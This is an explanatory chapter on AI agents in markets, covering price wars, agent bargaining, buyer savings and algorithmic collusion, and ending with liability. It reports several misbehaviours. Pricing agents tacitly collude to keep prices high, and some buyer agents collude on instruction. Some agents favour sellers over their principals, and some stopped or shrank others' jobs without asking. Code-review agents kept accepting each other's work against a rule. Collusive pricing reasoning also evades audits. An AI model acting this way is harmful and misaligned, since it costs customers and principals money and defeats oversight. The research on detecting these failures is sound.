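| Cheapest competitor's price | Profit from undercutting it | Profit from charging €100 |
|---|---|---|
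| €90.00 | €3,184 | €250 |
| €75.00 | €1,984 | €250 |
| €55.00 | €384 | €250 |
| €53.20 | €240 | €250 |

Prices therefore fall in small steps from 100 euros to about 53. The next garage to reconsider its price then raises it back to 100, and the others follow until only the cheapest still charges about 53. That garage can now charge 99.80 and still be the cheapest, which raises its profit from about 250 euros to 3,984. The others start undercutting it, and the cycle repeats.

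If all buyers compared prices, competition would push garages to charge their cost of 50 euros. If none did, every garage would charge 100 euros. When only some buyers compare, no set of fixed prices is stable, because at least one garage can always gain by changing its price.

Prices swing more widely for information that costs nothing to copy. If five sellers offered the same dataset at no cost, they would profit from undercutting each other until the price reached 6.25 euros, and then the price would jump back to 100 euros. A buyer's agent that can wait a few hours could save a lot of money.

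Greenwald and Kephart also tried two other ways of setting prices. In the terms of this example, the average profits per garage were:

| How the garages set prices | Profit per 100 buyers |
|---|---|
| At random, from the range that game theory recommends | €255 |
| By undercutting | €515 |
| In small steps, reversing whenever profit falls | €841 |
| All at €100, as a cartel would | €1,000 |

The price war was better for sellers than the game-theoretic solution, because prices were well above cost for much of each cycle. The simplest programs, which ignored their competitors, earned the most and ended up charging almost as much as a cartel would.

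But that outcome is fragile. In a later version with somewhat different buyers, Kephart and colleagues put one undercutting seller among four that adjusted their prices in small steps. The undercutter earned 78% more than it would have by adjusting in small steps too, so every seller had a reason to switch to undercutting. Once all five had switched, each earned 13% less than before.

A seller that plans ahead can shorten a price war. Kephart and colleagues trained a software seller to consider future as well as immediate profits, and tested it against a single competitor that undercut its prices. The trained seller followed the price down part of the way, then cut its own price sharply, which led the competitor to return to the high price. This raised both sellers' profits by more than 20%, at their customers' expense.

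Sellers also gain by changing prices faster than their competitors, so they have a reason to check each other's prices increasingly often. Kephart and colleagues imagined a bookshop that reprices a million titles a day, which would send a million daily requests to a price-comparison service without buying anything. They expected such services to start charging for each request, which would make the price of a book an information good too.

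The comparison service might then gain the most. If buyers have no other practical way to compare prices, the service can set its fees so that nearly everyone compares, which forces sellers to cut their prices to cost. Buyers then pay very little for the good, but the fee takes nearly all their savings.

### Competing on quality

Price wars depend on buyers who will switch sellers to save a few cents. In an IBM Research simulation, sellers of an information service each had a fixed level of quality and competed only on price. All five pricing methods led to a stable price when buyers cared mostly about quality, but most of them led to large, repeated price wars when buyers cared mostly about price.

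The researchers attribute this to the shape of the "profit landscape", which shows a seller's profit at every combination of prices. With the five garages, the landscape has a cliff, because undercutting the cheapest competitor by 20 cents brings in 75 customers at once. A buyer who values a careful inspection won't leave a good garage to save 20 cents. The landscape is probably much smoother with such buyers, so each garage can find a price it has no reason to change.

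When Kephart and colleagues let sellers change quality as well as price, both moved in cycles in some markets. Where quality was fixed, higher-quality and lower-quality sellers sometimes fought separate price wars until the higher-quality sellers suddenly cut their prices to compete with the lower-quality ones.

Sellers of information also have to choose what to cover. Kephart and colleagues simulated brokers who bought articles and resold them to readers with different interests. When all subjects were equally popular and articles were fairly expensive to send and read, five brokers each settled on a different subject, which was the best result for both brokers and readers. When some subjects were more popular, the brokers kept leaving their own subjects to undercut each other in the most profitable one. Prices for that subject fell, but readers with less common interests sometimes had no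 broker, and readers as a whole were often worse off. A market for car reports could end up with ten cheap reports on a popular hatchback and none on an old van.

Brokers that considered only a few small changes at a time often stayed with their own subjects for long periods, while brokers that checked every possible price and subject did not. Pricing software that searches more thoroughly may therefore make an information market less stable.

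### When it pays to model the other agents

An agent can try to predict what other agents will do instead of only reacting to them. Vidal and Durfee tested when this is worth the effort, using three levels of agent. A level-0 seller learns only from its own results, such as that a price of 90 euros usually wins a sale. A level-1 seller also records what its competitors have charged and predicts their next prices. A level-2 seller assumes its competitors are making such predictions too.

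The experiments used markets with eight sellers and five buyers, with 10,000 auctions per run and 100 runs of each setup. When all the sellers offered the same quality, the price settled and a level-1 seller gained nothing from its predictions. When quality varied, prices kept moving and the level-1 seller won more often. Its share of sales rose in proportion to how often the price changed from one auction to the next.

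Price volatility affects a level-1 seller's advantage over a level-0 seller because the level-1 seller learns faster. It sees every competitor's price in every auction, while a level-0 seller learns only whether its own price won. When prices change slowly, both have time to learn. An agent could therefore measure price changes before using a more complicated model, but the exact relationship between volatility and the advantage differed from one mix of agents to another, so it would have to be measured in each market.

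The advantage also shrank as more sellers moved to level 1. Once more than four had done so, a similar level-0 seller earned more than they did. A level-2 seller won most of the time, but Vidal and Durfee had given it perfect knowledge of how the others made decisions, which no real seller would have.

Buyers gained most from the much simpler step of keeping track of the quality each seller delivered. Level-0 buyers did not do this and learned only what quality to expect at each price. Sellers of poor goods could therefore charge as much as sellers of good ones, and the sellers with the highest quality lost money. As more sellers offered poor quality, the average price rose at first, because buyers took a high price as a sign of quality.

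Level-1 buyers recorded the quality each seller had delivered and soon bought only from the best. Level-1 sellers then earned less than similar level-0 sellers, because they expected gullible buyers and charged too much. The buyers didn't need to predict each other, since there were enough copies for everyone. These buyers could all judge quality after paying, but someone who buys an inspection report often can't, so their agent's records would be much less useful.

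### Will cheaper trading help buyers?

The IBM simulations assumed that people wanted to trade. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to make trades they wouldn't otherwise have attempted if agents can find prices and negotiate terms cheaply. They build on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, including these, shape how people organise business.

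Suppose that comparing two datasets would save a buyer 5 euros but take 20 minutes. If the buyer values two minutes at 60 cents, as in the earlier example, those 20 minutes are worth 6 euros, which is more than the comparison would save. An agent that makes the comparison for 10 cents saves the buyer 4.90 euros.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect some of the gain to disappear. When everyone can send a hundred job applications without effort, employers have more to read and may make worse choices. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. Large price differences between shops remained after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected prices to converge. If products differ, easier searching can even raise prices, because buyers who find exactly what they want have less reason to switch to something cheaper.

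*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how prices and quality change when agents trade. Each consumer checks whether sellers meet a need, one requirement at a time, and later consumers learn from the results. The model separates the effect of making the same checks easier from the effect of letting consumers check more before they buy.

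Cheaper checks never hurt consumers in the long run and may help them, but more thorough checks can do harm if later consumers see only whether a seller passed or failed. Suppose a garage does excellent work on petrol cars but can't inspect hybrids. Agents for several hybrid owners ask about hybrids and reject the garage. If the market records only the rejections, agents for petrol owners may conclude that the garage is rarely suitable and stop asking, so it gets no chance to correct the impression. If the market also recorded the reason, those agents would know that it didn't apply to petrol cars.

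Kephart and colleagues had found a similar problem with subscriptions. Some readers wrongly concluded from a few poor issues that a service wasn't worth its fee. After they cancelled, they received nothing that could change their minds, so the seller had to lower its price from time to time to win them back.

In the model by Lucier and colleagues, more thorough checks can also raise prices by weakening competition. If an agent can ask only whether a garage inspects cars, ten garages may compete on price. If it can also ask about hybrids, electronics and Friday appointments, perhaps only one garage will pass, and it can charge more. The buyer gets a better match but may keep less of the benefit. The consumers in this model reason perfectly about probabilities, so the problem can arise even with ideal agents, but we can't infer from the model how often it would happen with language models.

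### Open and closed markets

Prices will also depend on which agents are allowed to trade with each other. In an open market, any buyer's agent could deal with any seller's, much as any browser can open any website. In a closed market, a company would decide which agents may join and how they find each other, as app stores do for apps.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform lends to its customers. An agent that belongs to the buyer can compare several platforms and remember what its principal likes. A platform's agent may work better on its own site, where it has access to more data, but it may also steer buyers towards whatever earns the platform most. (One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon.)

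A closed market can screen out fraudulent sellers and compensate buyers when something goes wrong. Its operator can also charge for access and for a high place in the results, and so could end up taking most of the savings, like IBM's comparison service. An open market makes that harder, because agents can go elsewhere. But someone still has to provide ways to find sellers, check their identities and settle disputes, and a company that does this well may become just as hard to avoid.

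Both kinds of market are developing. Amazon blocks outside agents, while the payment companies are trying to make their protocols work together. But a common payment protocol doesn't make a market open if the largest shop refuses to serve other companies' agents.

### Who keeps the savings

If agents save buyers money, sellers will look for ways to get it back. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates this with six car-rental firms and 200 renters, all played by language models. Each firm advertised a daily rate of about $70, although each rental cost the firm $80. It made up the difference with a refuelling charge of up to $15 and an optional extra of up to $12, which renters had to cancel online to avoid. Half the renters then got an assistant that could cancel the extra.

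The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when the firms didn't react, and $8.70 a day after the firms adapted. The firms raised their daily rates by $4.40 and lowered their fees, which recovered about half of the fee income they had lost, though that share is very uncertain.

Of the remaining saving, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all. Without an assistant, these renters ended about 15% of days without a booking and paid $120 for taxis. Firms can take back savings on fees by changing their prices, but they have little reason to take back the benefit of a completed booking.

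People without assistants might pay the higher rates and get none of the savings. A simpler simulation, with fixed rules instead of language models, predicted they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation they paid $0.38 more, with a margin of error of $0.94, so there may have been no effect.

This reassuring result is not very secure. In the first ten markets, people without assistants paid $1.71 more, just outside the margin of error. Twenty later markets lowered the average, but the paper's discussion of its limits still describes those twenty as unfinished.

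The sellers' behavior mattered more than the assistants' abilities. When a different family of language models played every role, people without assistants saved $4.70 a day. In another test, Huang and Xiao let a pricing program set the fees, and most of them disappeared. An assistant then saved people $5.10 a day instead of $10.40, because there were fewer fees to avoid. Firms could also protect their fees by making cancellation difficult. When renters could cancel only by phone, the share of assisted renters who cancelled in time fell from 97% to 13%.

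The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while field research has found that only 0.1 to 1% of real shoppers open a software licence. A similar trick in an information market would be to sell a cheap report that comes with a subscription. The sample mandate for the used car forbids subscriptions, which would help its principal, but sellers who lost subscription income might raise the price of the report.

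### Many agents making the same mistake

A market price combines many people's judgements, so it can be fairly accurate even if each person is wrong, as long as their mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 agents estimate what a dataset is worth, and each is typically off by 20 euros. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by only 2 euros. If all the agents run on the same model and make the same mistake, the average is typically off by 20 euros. Even if only half the variance in their errors is shared, it is typically off by about 14 euros.

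Sellers would then produce whatever the agents overvalue. If a popular model overvalued long reports, garages would write longer ones and charge more for them. The high price would look like evidence that people wanted long reports, even though nobody had asked for them.

Agents that reason alike can also interfere with each other. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested resources for up to eight jobs. In some groups, all nine agents had the same number in their prompts, while in others each agent had a different number. With OpenAI's Sol model, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when the numbers were the same and 7.25 when they were different. The gain was similar with Google's Gemini.

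The experiment used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only how they were grouped. Overall, the agents chose the more popular option about equally often in both, so the gain came from a better mix of choices within each group. A small random difference won't always be enough, because the Haiku model chose the same option in every condition. The experiment involved no prices, but a similar problem could arise if a thousand agents all contacted the same garage first.

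Shared mistakes are more dangerous when agents trade quickly. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers attribute to automated trading. The paper argues that a vast agent economy, closely connected to the human one, is likely to emerge by accident, and that people should design it deliberately instead. For example, agents might trade in a partly separate market with its own currency, and the authorities could control its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among agents would then be less likely to spread to the human economy.

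A completely separate market would be useless, because an agent that wants a car inspected, for example, has to pay a garage that buys its tools in euros. Many companies and governments would have to agree on the barriers, since no single one controls how closely the two economies are connected. A marketplace could adopt a more modest rule by itself, such as a limit on how often sellers may change their prices. Such a limit would also weaken the incentive to reprice ever faster.

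### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents with different principals can also produce bad results for the group, even when none of them is meant to harm anyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person their own agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The people had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The single agent got better results for the group in all four settings.

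The gap was largest when the computing budget was too small for everyone's work. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents from some other companies instead stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, four to seven times per run.

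More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could read shared notes on patients, teams without private messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models. Agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. Opus's agents tended to offer urgent patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Better rules closed much of the gap, and sometimes all of it. When the researchers told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, to use what relatives told them and to finish the booking before ending the call, Opus's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3% without these instructions. In another setting, four people wanted software changes approved before a deadline. Separate Opus agents did about as well as the best team with a leader once they were told which changes had priority.

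A market can't simply replace all its agents with one, because that agent would know the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. But the market can set rules for sharing scarce resources. If five buyers want an inspector's only free hour on Friday, an auction can settle who gets it without discussion, although it favours the buyer who can pay most over the one who most needs the report.

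### Agents that bargain over licences

Agents could have many copyright licences to trade. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. One of the largest, between OpenAI and the newspaper owner News Corp, was reportedly worth more than $250 million. A novelist or photographer doesn't have News Corp's bargaining power, and negotiating with each one separately would cost an AI company more than most of the licences are worth.

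Jurcys and Fenwick propose giving every creator an agent that negotiates for them. Their imaginary novelist, Alice, might let researchers analyse her books for free but charge 10 cents for commercial use. When an AI company's program requests a passage from Alice's agent, the agent checks her rules and either quotes a price or refuses. The exchange takes a fraction of a second, and Alice never has to see it.

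They also describe several ways this could go wrong. If Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent gives up after two, they will never make a deal, even if the discounted price would suit both. This could happen thousands of times before anyone noticed. Two co-authors might also give their agents conflicting instructions, so that one grants a licence to their book and the other refuses it.

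An agent can misread demand as well. Suppose twelve buyers ask for the same passage at once, and each would pay up to 10 cents. Alice's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price from 5 cents to 15. All twelve leave, and Alice earns nothing instead of 60 cents. The agent priced the passage as if supply were limited, although it could sell a copy to everyone. Agents that keep switching to the cheapest source could also make creators' income unstable, and agents that cooperate too well could keep prices high.

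To deal with these failures, Jurcys and Fenwick outline, but do not detail, a mix of legal rules, technical standards and supervisors who step in when agents fail. For small licences, a published price would be simpler. It would avoid mismatched bargaining rules, and Alice could adjust it once a month after looking at her sales. Co-authors would still have to agree on the price, but only once.

Neither bargaining nor a published price helps if an AI company can copy the book without asking. Creators can already put a machine-readable "no AI" notice on a web page, but it works only if the company's software is set to follow it. Alice's agent needs either a technical barrier to copying or a legal right that she can afford to enforce. Otherwise, companies that ignore the agent will pay less than those that deal with it.

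## Detecting and preventing collusion

In the price war between the five garages, each earned only about half of what it would have earned in a cartel. Sellers' agents might therefore learn to stop undercutting each other, even if nobody tells them to. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when prices stay above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

Buyers' agents can also collude to hold prices down. Shekkizhar and colleagues instructed buyers' agents in a simulated car market to coordinate. Some models did so in almost every market, and one agent proposed choosing a single buyer to close the deal "so we don't bid each other up". Agents running on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused, and the Opus agent called the plan bid rigging. No model colluded without such instructions.

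An agent can also side with the seller against its own principal. Suppose two garages offer equally good reports for 100 and 120 euros, and the more expensive one pays the agent's provider a commission of 15 euros. If the agent picks that garage, its principal pays 20 euros more than necessary, although no market price has changed. Principals can also lose out without a secret deal. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw some agents give in, putting the other side's satisfaction ahead of their principal's instructions.

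### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two garages sell identical inspection reports that cost 50 euros each to produce. Every week, 100 buyers each want one report, will pay up to 100 euros for it, and choose the cheaper garage. If both garages charge 100 euros, each gets half the buyers and earns 2,500 euros a week. If one cuts its price to 99, it gets all the buyers and earns 4,900 euros, which is 2,400 more.

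Suppose the other garage's program responds to any cut by setting its price at 60 euros for two weeks. The first garage has to match this price, and then both return to 100. During those two weeks each earns 500 euros a week instead of 2,500, so the garage that cut its price has lost 4,000 euros to gain 2,400. If both programs have learned that a cut brings this response, neither cuts its price, and they don't need to exchange a message to keep prices at 100 euros.

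The threat doesn't deter an impatient seller. If a garage values a euro next week at less than about 70 cents today, cutting the price is still profitable. Cutting is also profitable if the competitor notices only half of all price cuts, because the expected loss is then 2,000 euros, less than the gain. With five garages, each would earn only 1,000 euros a week at the high price and could gain 3,900 by undercutting the others. The price would have to stay at 60 for five weeks to cancel that gain.

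### Why a high price isn't proof

The usual measure of collusion is

(observed price − competitive price) / (cartel price − competitive price).

One measure of collusion places the observed price on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a cartel would charge. If the competitive price is 10 euros, the cartel price is 14 and the observed price is 12.20, the measure is 2.20/4, or 0.55.

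Researchers can calculate the competitive and cartel prices exactly in a simulation, but they have to estimate them in a real market. If costs had risen without anyone noticing, so that the competitive price was 11.50 and the cartel price 14.50, the same 12.20 would score only 0.23. Sellers may also charge too much without colluding, because their software is bad at pricing.

Most research on the subject builds on an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two sellers' programs set prices using Q-learning. Each program learned by trial and error how well each price worked, given the prices that both sellers had last charged. After each round, it moved its score for the chosen price towards the profit it had just made plus the discounted future profit it now expected. The programs had no instructions to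 collude and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their profits were 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, with no training for the task.

Calvano and colleagues looked for evidence of collusion beyond high profits, because in earlier research, programs with no memory and no concern for the future had also restricted competition. Those programs couldn't have been punishing anyone and had probably just failed to learn the best strategy. To rule out this explanation for their own results, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The competitor cut its price too, and then both prices gradually went back up, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.

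Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, which averaged 0.67 on the price measure. When they forced one program to cut its price, the competitor's price fell in 1,013 pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the cartel level, the competitor's price still fell in 960 pairs. A program that cuts its price in response to a rise isn't protecting a cartel in any ordinary sense. In nearly all the pairs, prices would have returned to the same pattern after any disturbance.

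They also found that the single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts, but that the best possible change of strategy would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Prices stayed high because the programs never found that strategy. A forced price cut therefore shows how competitors react and whether that cut would be profitable, but it can't show that the reaction keeps prices high. A better test would also force price rises and calculate the most profitable alternative strategy.

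Some programs seem to learn punishments that work. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern learning method and found that in 36% of simulations, punishments made one-round price changes unprofitable. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last without punishment, so a regulator who looks only for punishment can miss these cases.

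Customers pay the same high price whether sellers have overlooked a profitable price cut or would punish a competitor for making one. A competitor with better software could bring the price down in the first case, but in the second it may decide to charge the high price too.

### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues told their agents to seek the highest long-term profit, using one of two prompts, with 21 runs for each. One prompt included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a cartel's. A business owner could easily write either the warning or the reminder without thinking about competitors.

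The agents also kept notes from one round to the next, and some notes mentioned the danger of a price war. Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the reason for the high prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

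*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such prices survive when sellers differ. The agents used a fairly small open model from DeepSeek, and each combination had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. "Patient" agents were prompted to value future profits, and "short-sighted" ones to care only about the current round. The last column shows the collusion measure, calculated from the paper's prices and demand formula.

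| Sellers | Average price | Collusion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 0.32 |
| Two patient, but one can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 0.23 |
| Two patient, on a larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | 0.67 |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 1.00 |
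| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 0.26 |

Differences between agents in patience, data and type of software lowered prices a lot, while a difference in model size hardly affected them. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one to follow it.

The effect of adding sellers is weaker than the paper suggests. Keppo and colleagues report that five sellers charged only 3% above the competitive price, but they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By their own demand formula, five sellers would charge about $1.31 under competition, so the observed price was about 15% too high. Three sellers charged exactly what a cartel of three would. (The prices for five sellers and for the Q-learning pair hadn't settled by the last round, so those figures are less certain.)

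Collusion was also less fragile with a more capable model. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a patient agent and a short-sighted one charged $2.00 on average, and two patient agents charged $2.31. A two-seller cartel would charge $1.92. At $2.31, the sellers lose so many customers that their profits are only about 14% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. The high price hurts buyers, but it looks more like bad pricing than a successful cartel.

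*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three seller agents could message each other during ten rounds. Each sale cost the seller 10, and the seller with the lowest price won every buyer. A run counted as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also recommended thinking long-term, and in three of five when it added a patient personality. Even if the prompts had no effect, a gap as large as the one between none and three would arise by chance about one time in six. Sellers could send messages in every run, so the experiment can't show whether messaging made collusion more likely.

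### Habits that outlast their cause

A marketplace that discovers collusion might remove the reward for it or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies, but on agents that checked each other's computer code rather than on sellers. The two agents in each pair were allowed to accept each other's work only after reading the complete test log, which was always too long to send. They therefore had to reject everything to follow the rule, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono let 15 pairs on each of three models play until both agents had accepted twice, then changed the conditions.

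Even after being told that the reward had ended, the pairs still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of later episodes, depending on the model. When a fresh agent replaced one of the pair without a reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent kept accepting in 56 to 99% of cases. If the reward continued, joint acceptance often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it appeared within five episodes in half the runs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. Erasing both agents' memories ended it completely.

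The language models carried their habits over to new partners, but the Q-learning programs' habits worked only with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learning programs that had trained separately, the collusion measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for Cahyono's result, though. None of the agents could satisfy the rule, and the work was usually fine, so accepting a summary was a fairly sensible workaround. Once the agents could send complete logs, they rejected 133 of 135 faulty pieces of work. Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but fresh agents had no competitive habit to return to, so it was impossible to tell persistence from inertia. Erasing a seller's memory may do less in a market than in this experiment, because a new agent can read the old prices in the public record and continue them.

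### Would it happen in a real market?

Sceptics point out that most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that sellers widely use it. Q-learning is also slow. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, during which costs, products and competitors would all change. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but the re-pairing test suggests that much of what it learned would be useless against a program it had not trained with. Keppo and colleagues add that real sellers differ in their software, data and goals.

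Others reply that speed is no longer much of an obstacle. At one round a minute, Frick's programs could learn to collude in about 35 days, and Fish and colleagues' 300 rounds would take five hours. Sellers may also be less varied than sceptics assume, because many buy their software from the same few companies. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) notes that self-learning programs are increasingly popular with firms that supply pricing software to small sellers on platforms like Amazon.

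The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues cite a study in which pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had only helped each station understand its customers, a station should have benefited whether or not its neighbours used it. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how.

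Collusion seems most likely where two or three sellers use similar software, can see each other's prices and expect to stay in business. Many local markets for car inspections fit that description, but a global market for web searches probably doesn't.

### When copies cost nothing

The collusion measure requires a competitive price, which is hard to determine for information goods. Suppose two sellers each spend 3,000 euros compiling the same repair records, and 100 buyers would each pay up to 100 euros for a copy. Additional copies cost nothing to make, so undercutting could push the price almost to zero, and neither seller would recover its costs. If the sellers split the buyers equally, each must charge 60 euros to break even.

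Suppose both sellers charge 70 euros. The collusion measure is 0.70 if the competitive price is set at zero and 0.25 if it is set at 60. One could also argue for 30, which gives 0.57, because compiling the same records twice was wasteful and a single seller could have broken even at that price. Using zero would lead a regulator to accuse every seller that charges enough to stay in business, but accepting any break-even price would excuse wasteful duplication.

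Sellers can also avoid competing by covering different subjects. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language models running competing firms divided the products among themselves without communicating. If one seller covers petrol cars and the other hybrids, buyers can't compare prices for either subject. Such a division may be innocent, and it can even suit buyers, as it did in the IBM simulations of information brokers. A warning sign would be a seller that stays out of a profitable subject for years when it could enter cheaply.

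Buyers can exploit free copying as well. If 100 buyers each value the records at 40 euros, the records are worth 4,000 to them in total. If their agents buy one copy for 40 and pass it around, the seller can't recover the 3,000 it spent and won't compile any more records. A licence can forbid sharing, but the seller still has to detect it.

Competitors can read x402 payments on the public ledger. This could help colluding sellers notice when one of them secretly offers a discount, which they must do before they can punish that seller.

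### Remedies

Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage companies to use different kinds of pricing software. A marketplace that supplies sellers with agents could also offer several kinds. But offering a large and a small model isn't enough, since that pair colluded almost as well as two equal ones. Sellers also have a reason to choose the same kind as their competitors if it keeps prices high.

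Limits on communication mainly prevent explicit agreements. A marketplace could let sellers' agents message buyers but not each other. This would hinder honest sellers little, but it wouldn't have changed Fish and colleagues' results, because those agents only saw prices. Hiding competitors' past prices is a stronger limit. It reduced collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, but it is hard to do in practice because buyers need to compare prices and any seller can pose as a buyer. Keppo and colleagues also cite research in which a platform undermined collusion by directing customers towards cheaper sellers. This rewards a seller for cutting prices before competitors can respond, without disadvantaging buyers.

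Sealed bids make it harder to match a competitor's price, but sellers can still collude. In the earlier auction, the winner received the second-lowest bid, 80 euros. If the seller who made that bid stays out, the winner receives the third seller's 110, and the two can take turns staying out of later auctions. Fish and colleagues found results similar to those of their pricing experiment when language models bid in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. A buyer can limit the damage by setting a maximum price, inviting new sellers and keeping losing bids secret after the auction so that colluding sellers can't check on each other.

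A seller could also instruct its agent not to collude. With GPT-5-mini, this lowered prices to about $1.04 when both agents were patient, barely above the cost of $1.00. A seller has little reason to add an instruction that leaves it almost no profit, and an outsider can't easily check whether it has added one. Cahyono cites another experiment in which a rule in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked.

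Auditors can learn more if they have a copy of the pricing program. They can run it against copies of itself and against unfamiliar competitors, force prices up and down, and reword the prompt. Without the program, a regulator has to rely on market data. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proposed statistical test of whether a seller's prices are plausible without collusion.

Reading an agent's stated reasons isn't enough to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that honest reasoning and competitive pricing didn't go together. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intentions, but the model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices also kept them above the competitive level. An auditor has good reason to investigate if an agent's reasoning mentions avoiding a price war, but an innocent explanation is only weak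 evidence that the agent isn't colluding.

The most direct way to stop an agent from siding with sellers is to separate its provider's income from the deal. If every seller pays the same 5 euros per sale, the provider has no reason to favour the 120-euro report over the 100-euro one, but it still earns more if the agent buys something than if it buys nothing. A monthly fee from the principal removes that incentive too, though the provider then gains little from searching hard for a better price. A tester can check for steering by showing the agent the same two offers many times, switching which seller pays the commission, and seeing whether the agent's choice follows the commission.

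### What competition law prohibits

The American Antitrust Institute (2025) points out that people use "algorithmic collusion" to mean several different things. The law treats them differently, usually depending on whether the sellers had some kind of understanding.

In the United States, tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful, even if it leads to high prices. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the pricing-software cases brought so far all fit the traditional idea of an agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement, and their use of software was no defence.

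A provider shared by competing sellers is a harder case. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department sued it over its use of their confidential data. The settlement, published in 2026, restricts the use of competitors' nonpublic information. By contrast, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing software. California law goes a little further. Since January 2026, it has explicitly banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices.

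EU law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Companies may still watch their competitors' prices and adapt to them. In the *Eturas* case (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system whose operator sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it. An agent that receives such a message and silently complies could therefore expose its principal to the same presumption. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its algorithm.

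British law has a very similar ban. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller that had used repricing software to carry out an agreement with a competitor. The authority can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies without proving that anyone broke the law. Its predecessor concluded in 2014 that large cement producers were coordinating tacitly, and its remedies included restricting the letters in which they announced price rises. The authority could use this power to deal with two garages whose agents had learned to charge 100 euros without exchanging a message.

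## Deciding who answers for a bad deal

Even a careful agent will sometimes buy from a cheat, and then someone has to bear the loss. Suppose an agent pays 100 euros for a car inspection report that the vendor forged. The report shows no defects, so the principal, who wouldn't have bought the car without a clean report, buys it and loses 3,000 euros to a hidden defect. They could try to recover the 3,100 euros from the vendor, the agent provider, the marketplace where the agent found the vendor, or the company that handled the payment. They can't recover it from the agent, because software is not a legal person and so can't own money or be sued.

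### Whose act was it?

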